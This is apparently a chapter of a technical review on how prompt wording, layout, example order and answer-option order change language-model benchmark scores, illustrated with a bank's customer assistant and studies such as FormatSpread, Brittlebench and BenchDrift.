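The terms are the contributions of item difficulty, wording and run-to-run variation. To separate the last two, a tester has to send the same prompt several times. Suppose the model answers the late-fee item correctly in 9 of 10 runs under one phrasing and in 6 of 10 under another. The sample variance of 0.9 and 0.6 is 0.045, but some of this is chance, because ten runs give only an estimate of each probability. The estimated run-to-run variance is 0.10 for the first phrasing and 0.27 for the second, an average of 0.183. Dividing by the ten runs gives 0.018, so the estimated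 variance from wording is 0.045 − 0.018 = 0.027. With so few runs, the estimate for a single item is rough and can be negative, so testers should average it over many items.

The same control works for worst-case accuracy. A model that has a 95% chance of answering each item correctly on any run will get only 36% of items right on all of 20 runs, even if the prompt never changes. Sending the original prompt as many times as there are phrasings shows how far worst-case accuracy falls without any rewording, and only a further fall is evidence of a wording effect.

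Researchers often use temperature 0 instead of repeated runs. Thakur and colleagues state that this removes sampling noise. Errica, Siracusano and colleagues also fixed the random seed, but in *What Did I Do Wrong?* (2024) they describe their models' behaviour only as "quasi-deterministic". Romanou and colleagues likewise allow for some remaining variation, particularly in models that companies serve over the internet. A tester can check a particular model for this variation by resending a sample of prompts.

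Repeated runs don't show how the model would do on other items. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates "prediction noise", which a tester can measure by changing the random seed, from "data noise", which comes from having a limited sample of questions. Rerunning the same questions can't reveal the data noise. When every item appears under the same K templates with R runs each, the variance of the overall score is

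V_item/N + V_template/K + V_interaction/(NK) + V_run/(NKR)

V_template is the variance of effects that a template has on all items equally, and V_interaction is the variance of effects specific to a particular item and template. In the bank's four-item table, the phrasings have no overall effect and the flips are all interaction. Adding runs shrinks only the last term, and adding items doesn't change V_template. If templates shift the score with a standard deviation of 3 points, a score from one template has that uncertainty even with a million items, while averaging over ten templates reduces it to just under 1 point. Averaging over phrasings can't remove the effect of a fixed choice such as the temperature or scoring method. For such choices, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* recommends repeating the test with other settings or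 reporting the sensitivity alongside the score.

### Changes in the answers themselves

If one assistant tells every customer that the late fee is $35 and another gives a different wrong fee each time, both have a row of zeros in the table. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, object to accuracy-based measures for this reason and propose an index that doesn't use the correct answer. Let x_1 to x_K be phrasings of one item, r_j the model's reply to x_j, and L_j the number of tokens in that reply. The model's sensitivity on the item is

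ψ = (1 / (K(K − 1))) × sum over i and j of (1/L_j) × |log( P(r_j | x_i) / P(r_j | x_j) )|

and POSIX is the average of ψ over items. The tester collects the reply to each phrasing, computes how probable the model finds that reply after each of the other phrasings, and averages the change per token. Suppose the model replies "$25" to two phrasings, with probability 0.9 after one and 0.6 after the other, and "$25" is two tokens long. Then ψ = |ln(0.9/0.6)|/2, or about 0.20, although both customers get the same answer.

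POSIX can show how much a change of phrasing shifts the model's probabilities, even when the reply stays the same. Chatterjee and colleagues found that the index rises with the number of distinct replies and falls as the replies become more similar in meaning. But it can be high even when the replies differ only in wording. "$25" and "The late fee is $25" are the same answer, yet each may be improbable after the prompt that produced the other. The index also requires access to the model's probabilities, and the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of phrasings. An original and 20 variants need 420 comparisons for each item.

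Errica and colleagues propose two measures for classification, where a model assigns a text to one of C classes. Suppose the bank uses a model to sort messages into fee questions, investment requests and everything else, and a tester rewords the sorting instruction 30 times. Let p_c(x) be the average probability, over the 30 instructions, that the model puts message x in class c. Sensitivity is the entropy of these averages, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

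sensitivity(x) = −(sum over c of p_c(x) ln p_c(x)) / ln C

To measure how much a model's choice of class for a message depends on the wording of the instruction, a tester can classify the message under many instructions and divide the entropy of the chosen classes by the log of the number of possible classes. The result is 0 if the model chooses the same class under every instruction. With three possible classes, if 15 instructions lead to "fee question" and 15 to "investment request", it is ln 2/ln 3, or 0.63. The tester doesn't need correct labels.

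Consistency compares two messages, x and x′, that belong to the same true class:

consistency(x, x′) = 1 − ½ × (sum over c of |p_c(x) − p_c(x′)|)

Consistency shows whether the model treats messages of the same kind alike. If one fee question always goes to the right class and another goes there under only half the versions of the instructions, their consistency is 0.5. Llama 3 70B, given a simple prompt, had a sensitivity of only 0.043 and a consistency of 0.479 in Errica and colleagues' tests on Web of Science, a dataset with seven classes. Its errors had little to do with wording, so rewriting the prompt would probably not have helped much.

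When sensitivity is well above zero, Errica and colleagues take high consistency as a sign that rewordings cause similar mistakes across a class, and that carefully tuning the prompt could fix them. High consistency can't fully establish this, because the measure averages over the instructions before comparing messages. One fee question could fail under half the instructions and another under the other half, and the two could still have a consistency of 1.

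Sensitivity can also include run-to-run variation. If a model chose at random between two of the bank's three classes under every instruction, its sensitivity would again be 0.63, even though the wording had no effect. Errica and colleagues ran their experiments at temperature 0, which largely avoids this. At higher temperatures, a tester would need to compute the same scaled entropy for each instruction separately and subtract the average from the sensitivity.

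## Formatting, answer order and example order

A tester can change a prompt's layout, rearrange its few-shot examples or reorder its answer options without rewording the question. These changes avoid most disputes about whether two prompts are equivalent, since replacing a colon with a dash after "Question" doesn't change the correct answer. They have also produced some very large effects, mostly in models from before 2024.

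### How FormatSpread finds the best and worst layouts

Sclar and colleagues built a tool called FormatSpread to measure how much layout alone can change a model's accuracy on a task. It starts from a grammar, a set of rules that generates layouts. The basic unit is a field, which consists of a descriptor such as "Question", a separator such as ": " and a slot for text. Other rules join fields with a space, a line break or a symbol such as "||", and label the answer options with, for example, letters or Roman numerals. The grammar can change a descriptor's capitalization but not its wording, so it can turn "Question: What is the late fee?" into "QUESTION - What is the late fee?" but not into "Query: What is the late fee?". Separators that match in the original layout have to change together, and if the options become (i), (ii) and (iii), the instruction has to refer to them that way too.

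The grammar allows far more layouts than anyone could test, so FormatSpread draws a random sample. Even 320 layouts with 1,000 items each would take 320,000 replies. The tool avoids most of this work by treating the search as a bandit problem, named after a gambler who faces a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with unknown odds and wants to find the best one in few plays. Each layout is a machine, and each play tests one layout on a small batch of items. The search goes like this:

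1. For each layout, compute a probability distribution for its true accuracy from the verdicts so far.
2. Draw one random value from each distribution.
3. Test the layout with the highest value on a new batch of items and update its distribution.
4. Repeat until half the budget is gone, then look for the worst layout in the same way, testing the layout with the lowest value each time.

This method is called Thompson sampling. After S correct answers on N items, the distribution is Beta(α + S, β + N − S), where α and β represent what the tester expected beforehand. Suppose α = β = 1, and the model answers 16 of 20 items correctly with one layout and 12 of 20 with another. The second layout could still be the better one, and it gets the higher draw about 9% of the time, so the search occasionally returns to it. With 160 and 120 correct out of 200, the search would almost never return to it.

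FormatSpread reports the lowest and highest accuracy it finds as an interval. With 51,200 replies for 320 layouts, the interval's width was within 1 point of the true spread. A simpler method, which divides the same number of replies equally among the layouts, came within 4 points. It tests each layout on 160 items, too few to distinguish the best layout from one that scored well by chance.

### How much layout mattered

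The 76-point spread that people usually quote from this work was for LLaMA-2-13B on prompts with few-shot examples. The median spread across models and numbers of examples was 7.5 points, with 10 layouts for each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks.

Testing ten layouts gives only a lower bound on the spread. Sclar and colleagues estimate that going from 10 to 20 would widen it by at least 5 points on about 17% of tasks. When they searched 320 layouts, LLaMA-2-70B with one example had a median spread of 17.1 points and a maximum of 87.6, above the headline figure. GPT-3.5 had a median of 6.4 and a maximum of 56.2. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because the team ranked LLaMA's answer options by probability but required GPT-3.5's reply to begin with the exact answer. Such strict scoring may inflate the effect of layout.

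One task was to sort short passages into four types of stereotype. Removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. Random guessing would get about 25% right, so a model that scores 4.3% must be leaning towards answers that are wrong for nearly every passage. The colons probably changed which answers it leaned towards.

The team found no general rule for what makes a good layout. They took a layout, made two small changes in a row, and checked whether accuracy rose both times or fell both times. This happened in 32.4% of trials on multiple-choice tasks and 33.6% on the others. Both figures are close to the 33.3% expected by chance, since three different numbers can be arranged in six orders and two of those rise or fall steadily. A tester who tries to improve a mediocre layout step by step is therefore unlikely to arrive at a good one.

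A layout that suited one model often didn't suit another. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points in one layout, the other led by at least 2 points in a second layout with probability 14%. In 76% of these reversals, both leads were statistically significant on 1,000 items, so a tester who tried only one layout could have found a statistically significant lead for either model, depending on the layout.

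### The order of few-shot examples

Researchers had already found strong biases towards particular answers when studying few-shot examples. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) asked OpenAI's GPT-3 to label film reviews as positive or negative after seeing a few labelled reviews. With four examples, the 2.7-billion-parameter version scored from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%, depending only on the order of the examples. A prompt with two examples gave 88.5% accuracy when the negative review came first and 51.3% when the positive one did.

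The team traced much of this instability to GPT-3's tendency to repeat labels from the prompt. The model was more likely to predict labels that appeared often among the examples or near the end. A label's position could outweigh its frequency. After three positive reviews followed by one negative review, it labelled nearly 90% of test reviews negative. It also tended to predict words that are common in general. On a benchmark with equal numbers of articles in 14 categories, it predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

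If a bank used GPT-3 to sort customers' messages, and the last two examples in its prompt were investment requests, the model could misclassify many questions about late fees as investment requests.

In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (2021), Lu, Bartolo and colleagues tried all 24 orders of four example film reviews on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of several sizes. Some orders gave accuracy above 85% and others about 50%. An order's accuracy on one model did little to predict its accuracy on another. One order got 88.7% with GPT-2 XL and 51.6% with the next smaller GPT-2. Between the 2.7-billion and 175-billion-parameter versions of GPT-3, the rank correlation of the 24 orders' accuracies was 0.05.

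Lu and colleagues also compared patterns of labels, such as two positives followed by two negatives, and found that no pattern worked well for all the models. A preference for recent labels can't easily explain this by itself, since it should favour the same patterns in every model. It could explain the result if each model also had its own bias towards one label, because ending the examples with "negative" could then offset the bias in one model and add to it in another.

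Larger models were steadier on some tasks but not all. The full GPT-3 averaged 93.9% on the film reviews with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, but on Subj, another classification benchmark, it averaged 71.2% with a standard deviation of 7.3. These figures come from only two sets of examples in 12 orders each, because the model was expensive to run.

Bad orders failed mostly because the model gave nearly every text the same label, and Lu and colleagues used this pattern to pick better orders without labelled data. They had the model generate practice texts, ran each order on them, and chose the order with the highest entropy of predicted labels. If 95 of 100 predictions are positive, the entropy is 0.20, and if 50 are, it is 0.69, the maximum for two labels. Across 11 tasks, this kind of selection improved accuracy by a relative 13% on average. But the method favours orders that split the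 labels evenly, so it would work poorly for a bank where 95% of messages really are about fees.

### Calibration

Zhao and colleagues instead corrected the model's probabilities after the fact. They replaced the test review with content-free text such as "N/A" and asked for a label. An unbiased model should rate "N/A" as 50% positive and 50% negative. After one prompt with two examples, GPT-3 rated it 61.8% positive. The excess over 50% measures the bias that came from the prompt and the model itself.

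The correction divides each label's probability by the probability of the same label for the empty input:

score(label) = P(label | review) / P(label | "N/A")

Suppose the model now rates a lukewarm review as 58% positive and 42% negative. Uncorrected, the label would be positive. The corrected scores are

positive: 0.58 / 0.618 = 0.94
negative: 0.42 / 0.382 = 1.10

so the label becomes negative. The model had rated the review as less positive than a blank, and calibration treats this as evidence that the review is negative. With two labels, the method simply moves the cut-off for "positive" from 50% to 61.8%.

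Moving the cut-off can raise accuracy a lot. For another film-review prompt, GPT-3 would have classified 94% of reviews correctly with the best cut-off, 68%. With four examples, calibration raised the 2.7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on film reviews from 59.1% to 79.9%. The standard deviation across different sets of examples changed less, falling from 10.2 points to 7.8.

Lu and colleagues likewise found that calibration greatly raised accuracy but left large differences between orders. One reason is that, with two labels, a new cut-off can't change how the model ranks reviews from negative to positive. If an order of examples makes the model rank bad reviews above good ones, no cut-off will separate them correctly.

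Calibration also depends on the wording of the content-free input. In one comparison on film reviews, accuracy was 69.1% when this input was "the" and 79.4% when it was "the man.", compared with 66.5% without calibration. Zhao and colleagues therefore averaged over three inputs: "N/A", a mask symbol and an empty string.

### The order and labels of answer options

The order of the options in a multiple-choice question is also arbitrary. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, rearranged the options for GPT-4 and the older InstructGPT, using the correct answers to find the most and least favourable orders. On a logical-deduction benchmark, GPT-4's accuracy was 92.3% with the original orders, 84.2% with the least favourable and 97.3% with the most favourable. The 13-point gap between the least and most favourable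 orders was the smallest they found. The largest was about 75 points, for InstructGPT on the same benchmark.

These figures are extremes, not typical effects of reshuffling, and guessing can inflate them as it does best-case accuracy. The logical-deduction questions have three options, which can appear in six orders, so a model that guessed at random each time would show a gap of 91 points. A large gap may therefore mostly mean that the model doesn't know the answers.

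Pezeshkpour and Hruschka similarly suggest that order matters when a model is uncertain between two or three plausible options, and that its preference for certain positions then determines its choice. For example, order affected both models' answers to a question that asks what most items in shops are, even on sale, and includes "overpriced" and "expensive" among the options. When the researchers asked the models whether more than one option could be a highly probable answer, the models answered yes for over 94% of the sensitive questions. This supports the explanation only if they answer yes less often for other questions.

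A model can favor the first option because of its position or because it is labeled A. Either bias can change the model's score. Suppose a model answers 60% of the questions correctly wherever the correct option appears, and picks A on the rest. It scores 70% if the correct answers are spread evenly over four letters, 100% if a tester moves them all to A, and 60% if the tester moves them all to D.

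Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, ran this test on MMLU. The open model LLaMA-30B scored 53.1% with the correct answers in their original places, 68.2% with all of them at A and 41.2% with all of them at D. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored highest with the correct answers at C (74.2%) and lowest with them at D (60.9%), so the best position differed between the two models.

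To separate letters from positions, the team shuffled the letters, so that the options might run B, D, A, C down the page. In another test, they removed the letters and had the model give the text of its chosen option. They measured bias by computing accuracy separately for questions whose correct answer had each label, and taking the standard deviation of the four results. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU, they found:

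| Labels on the options | Imbalance, in points | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D in order | 5.5 | 67.2% |
| A, B, C, D shuffled | 5.1 | 63.9% |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 in order | 3.8 | 65.8% |
| None | 1.0 | 66.7% |

Most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's bias was towards letters rather than positions. Removing the letters nearly eliminated the imbalance, while shuffling hardly reduced it. If the model had favoured a position, shuffling would have reduced the imbalance by spreading that preference over all four letters. The bias is barely visible in overall accuracy because the correct answers are spread over the options, so gains at one letter offset losses at another.

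Position did matter for other models. LLaMA-30B and Falcon-40B still showed a pronounced imbalance without letters. For the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2, removing the letters slightly increased the imbalance on two of three benchmarks, perhaps because preferences for letters and positions had partly cancelled each other out.

Zheng and colleagues corrected for both preferences with a method similar to calibration. They showed the model a small share of the questions with the options in several orders, estimated how much probability it gave each letter regardless of the option's content, and divided this out on the remaining questions.

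In their main tests, Zheng and colleagues took the most probable letter as the answer, or, for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the first token of its reply. *Look at the Text* (2024) points out that the answers models write out in full may not be equally sensitive. But when Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo reason in writing before it answered, its imbalance on MMLU fell only from 5.5 to 4.5 points.

Some newer models have similar biases. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) moved the correct answers to each of the four positions in turn and found that some models avoided D. The test doesn't show whether they avoided the letter or the last place in the list. The models' scores on the original questions were very close to their averages over the four versions, so the bias had little effect on the benchmark's overall results.

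### Tests on models from 2024 and 2025

The effect of example order seems to have become much smaller. *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested open models with up to 27 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano, using ten sets of examples in ten orders each. The standard deviation across orders was about 1 to 4 points for every model and averaged 2.0. Changing the examples themselves had a similar effect, averaging 2.3 points. With ten orders, a standard deviation of 2 points typically means a gap of about 6 points between the best and worst orders, compared with more than 30 in the 2021 experiments. The studies used different tasks, though, and Li and colleagues' classification prompts had two examples of every label, which prevents one label from dominating.

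GPT-5 Nano's figure was 2.3 points, but some of this could be chance. Each accuracy was measured on 500 items. If the model's verdicts had an average run-to-run variance of 0.1 per item, repeating the identical prompt would alone produce a standard deviation of √(0.1/500), or 1.4 points.

Li and colleagues also searched for good orders using labelled practice items. For classification, the order that did best on the practice items, out of 128, reached 99% of the best order's accuracy on the test. But the best order for one maths benchmark was no better than average on another. The bank writes its own prompt template, so it could search once and keep the order it found. It would have to search again if it changed the task, and probably if it changed the model.

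Layout can still have large effects. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, changed only the character between few-shot examples and tried 30 possibilities, including a line break, a comma and "#". On MMLU, the scores of four open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families varied by 16 to 29 points. Llama-3.1-70B was about as sensitive as the 8-billion-parameter version. On ARC-Challenge, a benchmark of science questions, the same four models' scores varied by only 2 to 10 points, so the effect depends heavily on the test.

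The largest spread was 45.6 points, for GPT-4o on MMLU, but most of it came from two characters. GPT-4o scored 33.0% with a question mark between the examples and 48.9% with a colon. With the other 28 characters, it scored between 61.0% and 78.6%, a spread of about 18 points. Su and colleagues also had to score GPT-4o differently, by extracting a letter from its written reply, so some of the worst results may reflect failures to extract the letter.

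Testers normally separate examples with a line break, which was one of the best choices for the open models. Llama-3.1-8B scored 52.0% with a line break and 39.8% on average over all 30 characters, so most of the spread comes from separators that few testers would choose. The sensitivity seems avoidable even with odd separators. After Su and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, on ordinary instruction data, its MMLU accuracy stayed between 57.0% and 58.1% for all 30 characters.

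The team also report that changing the separator can put any model in the lead. Their MMLU results support this only if different models can use different separators. When the three smaller models all use the same separator, Qwen2.5-7B leads with 25 of the 30 separators, Gemma-2-9B leads with the other five, and Llama-3.1-8B never leads.

Naming the separator in the instruction raised average accuracy. For Llama-3.1-70B on a commonsense benchmark, the average rose from 52.2% to 77.8%. Naming the separator did not always reduce the differences in accuracy between separators. For Llama-3.1-8B on the same benchmark, the average rose from 29.9% to 57.8%, but the spread across separators grew from 29 to 46 percentage points because accuracy improved far more with some separators than with others.

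These studies don't cover the leading models of 2026. Su and colleagues tested no model released after 2024, and Li and colleagues tested GPT-5 Nano but not the full GPT-5 or any Claude model. Zhang and colleagues included GPT-5.4 in their padding experiments but didn't vary the layout of the question or the order of its options.

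## Paraphrases, synonyms and typing errors

The bank can control the layout of its own prompts, but not how its customers word or spell theirs. Estimates of how much these variations affect accuracy range from less than 1 point to more than 50. Much of the disagreement arises because researchers measure different things. Rewording can make many of a model's correct answers wrong and nearly as many of its wrong answers correct, so its average score hardly changes.

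### Reworded instructions and reworded questions

Mizrahi and colleagues (2024) reworded the instructions that come before the items and found that the same model could rank best or worst. Cao, Cai and colleagues reworded the questions themselves in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024). They had a language model write several versions of each query and looked at the one that gave the worst result. According to Romanou and colleagues, Cao, Cai and colleagues argued that this result is a lower bound on a model's capability and is more informative to users than an average. Even strong models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families did much worse under their worst phrasings. These phrasings were often hard to predict, so a bank using such a model might not be able to warn its customers which wordings to avoid.

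### Synonyms and sentence structure

Kostić and colleagues compared vocabulary changes with syntax changes on 23 models, from a Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters to a Qwen3 with 235 billion. They had Llama 3.3 70B rewrite three benchmarks, once with synonyms and once with altered syntax. For the syntactic version, a parser identified the parts of each sentence, and a set of rules picked a change that the sentence allowed, such as switching from active to passive voice. Llama then made that change. All 23 models answered at temperature 0 without few-shot examples.

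Synonyms lowered the average score more than syntax did on all three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Task | Drop from synonyms | Drop from syntax |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions | 7.72 points | 1.64 points |
| SQuAD | Finding the answer in a passage | 3.38 points | 2.72 points |
| AMEGA | Written answers about clinical cases | 1.25 out of 50 | 0.54 out of 50 |

The SQuAD figures are for F1, which measures how many words a model's answer shares with the reference answer.

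The 7.72 points probably overstate the effect of harmless rewording, because some of the synonyms replaced technical terms, as in the Maslow item. A small share of such items could produce the whole difference between synonyms and syntax. Llama 3.3 70B scored 80.4% on the original MMLU and lost 9.3 points to synonyms and 1.6 to syntax. If it had to guess among four options on every damaged item, its accuracy on those items would fall from about 80% to 25%, and damage to 14% of the items would explain the 7.7-point difference. If the damage only made items harder, it would have to affect more of them.

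The pattern across models also fits this explanation. Every model that scored above 60% on the original MMLU lost between 7.6 and 10.2 points, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. Damaged items would lower the scores of all able models by similar amounts. A weakness that all the models share, such as a reliance on familiar word combinations, would have the same effect, and Kostić and colleagues interpret the result this way. Human checks of the reworded items could distinguish between the two explanations.

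On SQuAD, where the paraphrasing model was not allowed to change the answer string in the passage, substituting synonyms lowered scores only slightly more than changing the syntax. We would expect this if altered answers caused much of the loss on MMLU. However, the tasks also differ in other ways, since a model can find a SQuAD answer in the passage but has to answer MMLU questions from what it learned in training.

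Kostić and colleagues also report that larger models lost more on MMLU, with a correlation of 0.84 between the drop and the logarithm of model size. However, the smallest models could not drop much because they already scored close to chance. Llama-3.2-1B scored 25.7%, about what guessing gives with four options, and lost 0.9 points. It is fairer to divide each drop by the model's lead over guessing. By that measure, GPT-OSS-120B lost 16% of its lead (9.7 of 61.1 points), Llama-3.1-8B lost 21% and Qwen3-4B lost 24%. On SQuAD and AMEGA, the larger models lost less even in absolute points.

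Rankings changed more on SQuAD and AMEGA than on MMLU. After the syntactic changes to SQuAD, GPT-OSS-120B rose from 14th place to 9th. But several neighbouring models had SQuAD scores within a few tenths of a point of each other, so small changes in score can reorder them.

### Typing errors and paraphrases

Brittlebench shows a much smaller effect of paraphrasing. Romanou and colleagues applied their changes to six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU, and asked each model for the letter of its answer. They ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, a setting in which it does little work before answering. For each benchmark, they took the change in a group that did the most damage, and then averaged these drops over the six benchmarks. In percentage points, the drops for six of the eight models were:

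| Model | Word-level changes | Added characters | Added context | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.50 | 16.47 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 |

The word-level group consists of typing errors, split and merged words, deleted function words and extra spaces. The figures include only the worst of these on each benchmark, so they are a poor guide to the effect of a typical change. In a separate comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 lost 2.79 points under three of the most damaging word-level changes, less than half the 6.49 points in the table. Typing errors alone lowered its MMLU score by roughly 2 points.

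Brittlebench's typing errors are also frequent. By default, each word has a 50% chance of getting one, a higher rate than in "Waht is the late fe?", where two of the five words are mistyped. Romanou and colleagues found that the accuracy of Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B fell fairly steadily as they added more errors. A single mistyped word from a customer should therefore lower accuracy much less than the table suggests.

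The "added characters" are five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at each end of the prompt. They hardly affected the two commercial models but lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by more than 20 points. This is the clearest difference in the table between the commercial and the open models. Word-level changes produced no such difference and lowered GPT-5's score about as much as Llama-3.1-8B's.

Paraphrases made almost no difference to average accuracy except for GPT-5. Even the worst of the three kinds of paraphrase (lexical, syntactic and free) lowered Claude Opus 4.5's average accuracy by only 0.38 points. Taking the worst of three would produce a small drop by chance even if paraphrasing had no effect.

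Both studies tested Llama-3.3-70B. It lost 9.3 points on MMLU when Kostić and colleagues swapped in synonyms, but only 0.88 points on average under the worst kind of paraphrase in Brittlebench. The second figure also covers five other benchmarks, so the two are not directly comparable. Still, the gap is large, and it may have to do with the answer options. Kostić and colleagues rewrote whole items, including the options, while Romanou and colleagues describe paraphrasing only the questions. If the options stayed as they were, the model could still have recognised an option such as "Hierarchy of needs".

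Romanou and colleagues suggest two explanations for their result. Models may cope well with paraphrases, or these paraphrases may have been unusually easy, because GPT-4o wrote them and tends to put questions into standard language, which other models may also prefer. If the second explanation is right, a bank that tests its assistant on machine-written paraphrases will get too favourable a result, because GPT-4o is unlikely to write "how much do u charge if im late", as a customer might, unless someone asks for it.

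GPT-5's 5.66-point drop remains unexplained. Minimal reasoning may be part of the cause, and Romanou and colleagues caution that GPT-5 would probably do better with more. They tested the effect of reasoning only on Claude Opus 4.5, by having it write out its reasoning before the answer (chain of thought). This made Claude more accurate on both clean and damaged questions. In about 4% of cases only the reasoned answer was correct, compared with 1.7% in which only the direct answer was. But the average drop from word-level changes shrank by only about 15%, from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

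Real messages often combine several kinds of change. In a case study of Qwen3-8B on MMLU, Romanou and colleagues applied changes in pairs, and some pairs lowered accuracy by about 45%, far more than either change alone. Accuracy also depended on which change came first. The study covered one fairly small model that was already sensitive to added characters, so its findings may not hold for larger models.

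### Rankings and shares of variance

A single change altered the ranking of Brittlebench's six open models in 63% of cases. This includes any swap in rank, even between two models with nearly equal scores, and the models' original scores were only about 2 to 10 points apart.

Without few-shot examples, adding quotation marks or line breaks changed the order of the models considerably, giving an average rank correlation with the original order of 0.63 to 0.67. Among six models, the correlation is 0.66 if one model falls three places and the three below it each move up one. Splitting words or adding spaces around punctuation had a smaller effect, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.91, where swapping two neighbouring models would give 0.94. Either kind of change could matter to a buyer choosing between two models a point apart, but a lead of 15 points would survive most of them.

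Romanou and colleagues also report that variance within items made up about half of the total variance in verdicts for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones, which had less variance overall. These shares are upper bounds on the effect of wording.

The within-item share of variance was above half for MMLU and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and lower for the other four benchmarks. Romanou and colleagues attribute this to saturation, arguing that once models can answer most of the questions, the remaining differences between them come from how well they handle surface changes. This is plausible for MMLU but less convincing for GPQA, which is hard for small open models that have to answer with a single letter. A model that is guessing may pick a different letter for each version of a question, which would also put most of its variance within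 items. The high share could therefore reflect saturation on MMLU and guessing on GPQA.

### Twenty rewordings of each problem

Many answers can flip between right and wrong when problems are reworded, even if the average score drops by only half a point. BenchDrift counts these flips. Thakur and colleagues gave eight open models, with 7 to 34 billion parameters, 500 problems each from MMLU, GSM8K (school maths) and MATH-Hard. Each problem had about 20 rewordings. Some were plain rephrasings or changes between active and passive voice. Others replaced names, added a persona, turned the problem into something like a program, or split it into a series of smaller questions. The models reasoned in writing before they answered.

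Averaged over all models and benchmarks, best-case accuracy was 74.7 points above worst-case accuracy. The results for GSM8K were:

| Model | Original wording | Worst case | Best case | Share of correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94.8% | 38.0% | 99.0% | 60% |
| Phi-4 | 93.4% | 38.2% | 99.2% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.6% | 27.6% | 98.2% | 68% |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 86.2% | 15.2% | 98.2% | 82% |
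| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.6% | 18.8% | 97.4% | 77% |
| Mistral-7B | 48.4% | 2.8% | 91.2% | 94% |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.0% | 4.4% | 88.8% | 91% |
| Granite-34B-Code | 48.0% | 1.4% | 88.6% | 97% |

The last column shows the drop from original to worst-case accuracy as a share of the original accuracy. For Phi-4, the drop is 55.2 points from an original 93.4.

These losses are consistent with the small averages in Brittlebench. Romanou and colleagues looked for the kind of paraphrase that lowered scores most across a whole benchmark, whereas Thakur and colleagues allowed the most harmful rewording to differ from problem to problem. The persona and question-series versions also differ more from the original than an ordinary paraphrase does, and faulty rewordings may inflate the losses.

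Some of the failures may also come from how the team ran a model or extracted its answers, rather than from the maths or the wording. Qwen3-8B got 48.0% on the original GSM8K problems, while the older and slightly smaller Qwen2.5-7B got 87.6%, even though Qwen3-8B was ahead on MMLU.

Single rewordings had more moderate effects. Splitting a problem into a series of questions turned 48.9% of models' correct answers into wrong ones. The rate was 41.2% for the program-like form, 27.9% for retelling the problem as a story, and 11.7% for adding whitespace, the lowest of all 32 kinds of change. Whitespace can't make a school maths problem ambiguous, so bad paraphrasing is unlikely to explain the 11.7%. But without repeated runs, some of it could be run-to-run variation.

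The same kinds of change tended to do the most damage across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.77 between pairs of models. Thakur and colleagues conclude that fragility comes from the rewording, not the model. That may be right, but faulty rewordings would produce the same pattern. If splitting a problem into questions sometimes drops a measurement, every model will fail those versions. But at least some of the damaging versions look sound. In one example, a shop sells apples at $3 and oranges at $5, and John buys four apples and two oranges. Qwen3-8B found the total of $22 when the problem was a story, but not when it was a list of variables such as "apple_price = 3" with an instruction to compute the total cost.

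Added length alone doesn't explain why rewordings broke correct answers. Shorter versions broke 28.9% of them, compared with 19.6% for versions of about the same length and 34.7% for versions more than twice as long. Thakur and colleagues also measured how confident a model was in its original reply, using the average probability it had given to the reply's words. Rewordings broke 38.1% of the correct answers with low probabilities and 18.5% of those with high ones. Low confidence is thus a useful warning sign, but the bank couldn't treat confident answers as safe.

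A tester with a limited budget can use a subset of the rewordings. In the analysis of random subsets described earlier, a single rewording missed most of the problems that could flip, but eight were enough to find 88% of those found with the full set.

### Do stronger models depend more on wording?

Thakur and colleagues conclude that the best models on a benchmark have the scores that depend most on the wording. Their evidence is the difference between the share of problems lost and the share gained, which rises almost linearly with original accuracy (correlation 0.98). Models with an original accuracy above 60% always lost more problems than they gained.

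Most of this follows from arithmetic. A model can lose only problems it got right and gain only problems it got wrong. Suppose every model loses 70% of its correct answers to some rewording and gains 70% of its wrong ones. A model with 90% accuracy then loses 63 points and gains 7, while a model with 30% accuracy loses 21 and gains 49. The first has a net loss of 56 points and the second a net gain of 28, although both are equally sensitive to wording. If net change were plotted against accuracy, such models would fall exactly on a straight line.

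The share of its correct answers that each model loses is more informative. On GSM8K, GPT-OSS-20B loses 56.8 of its 94.8 points, or 60%, and Mistral-7B loses 45.6 of 48.4, or 94%. The stronger model loses more points because it starts with more, but it keeps a larger share of them. The pattern is the same on MATH-Hard, where GPT-OSS-20B loses 74% of its correct answers and Mistral-7B loses all of them. On MMLU the shares are nearly equal, at 71% for GPT-OSS-20B and 74% for Mistral-7B.

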